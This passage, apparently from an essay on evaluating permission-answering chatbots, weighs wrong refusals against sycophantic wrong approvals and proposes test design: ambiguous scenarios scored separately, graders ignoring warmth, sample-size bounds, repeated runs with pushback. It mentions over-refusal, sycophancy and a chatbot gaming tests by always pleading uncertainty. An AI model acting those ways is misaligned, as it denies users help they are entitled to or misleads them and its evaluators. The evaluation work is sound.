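Users' wishes have no effect on the chatbot that mostly refuses, and it gives the fewest wrong approvals. But if most of the things people ask about are allowed, it does more harm than the one that mostly approves. A developer who reported only sycophancy would miss this. Which mistake is worse also depends on the stakes. For someone asking about a benefit she needs to live on, a wrong refusal could do more harm than a wrong approval.

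Some test scenarios should leave out the governing text or make it ambiguous. In these, the chatbot should say that it can't tell whether the action is allowed, and say whom to ask. The developer should score these scenarios separately, because otherwise a chatbot could do well by always claiming not to know.

Graders should judge what the answer permits and ignore how warm it is. When Isley and colleagues made human replies more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the new versions scored considerably higher on common measures of sycophancy. The chatbot should also answer at its usual length, because forcing it to say yes or no changes the result. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites evidence that one-word answers depend on the instruction that forces them. Graders could also follow *FIGS* by reading the opening sentences first and recording what a hurried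 user would take from them.

If a chatbot approves none of 250 forbidden acts, the developer can be 95% confident only that its true rate of wrongly approving such acts is below about 1.2%, provided that the scenarios resemble real requests. That happens to be roughly the rate at which a chatbot's "yes" could justify the tenant in subletting against the first lawyer's advice. To allow for users who argue or ask again, the developer should add a round of pushback and run every request five times, counting a forbidden act as wrongly approved if any attempt produces a "yes".
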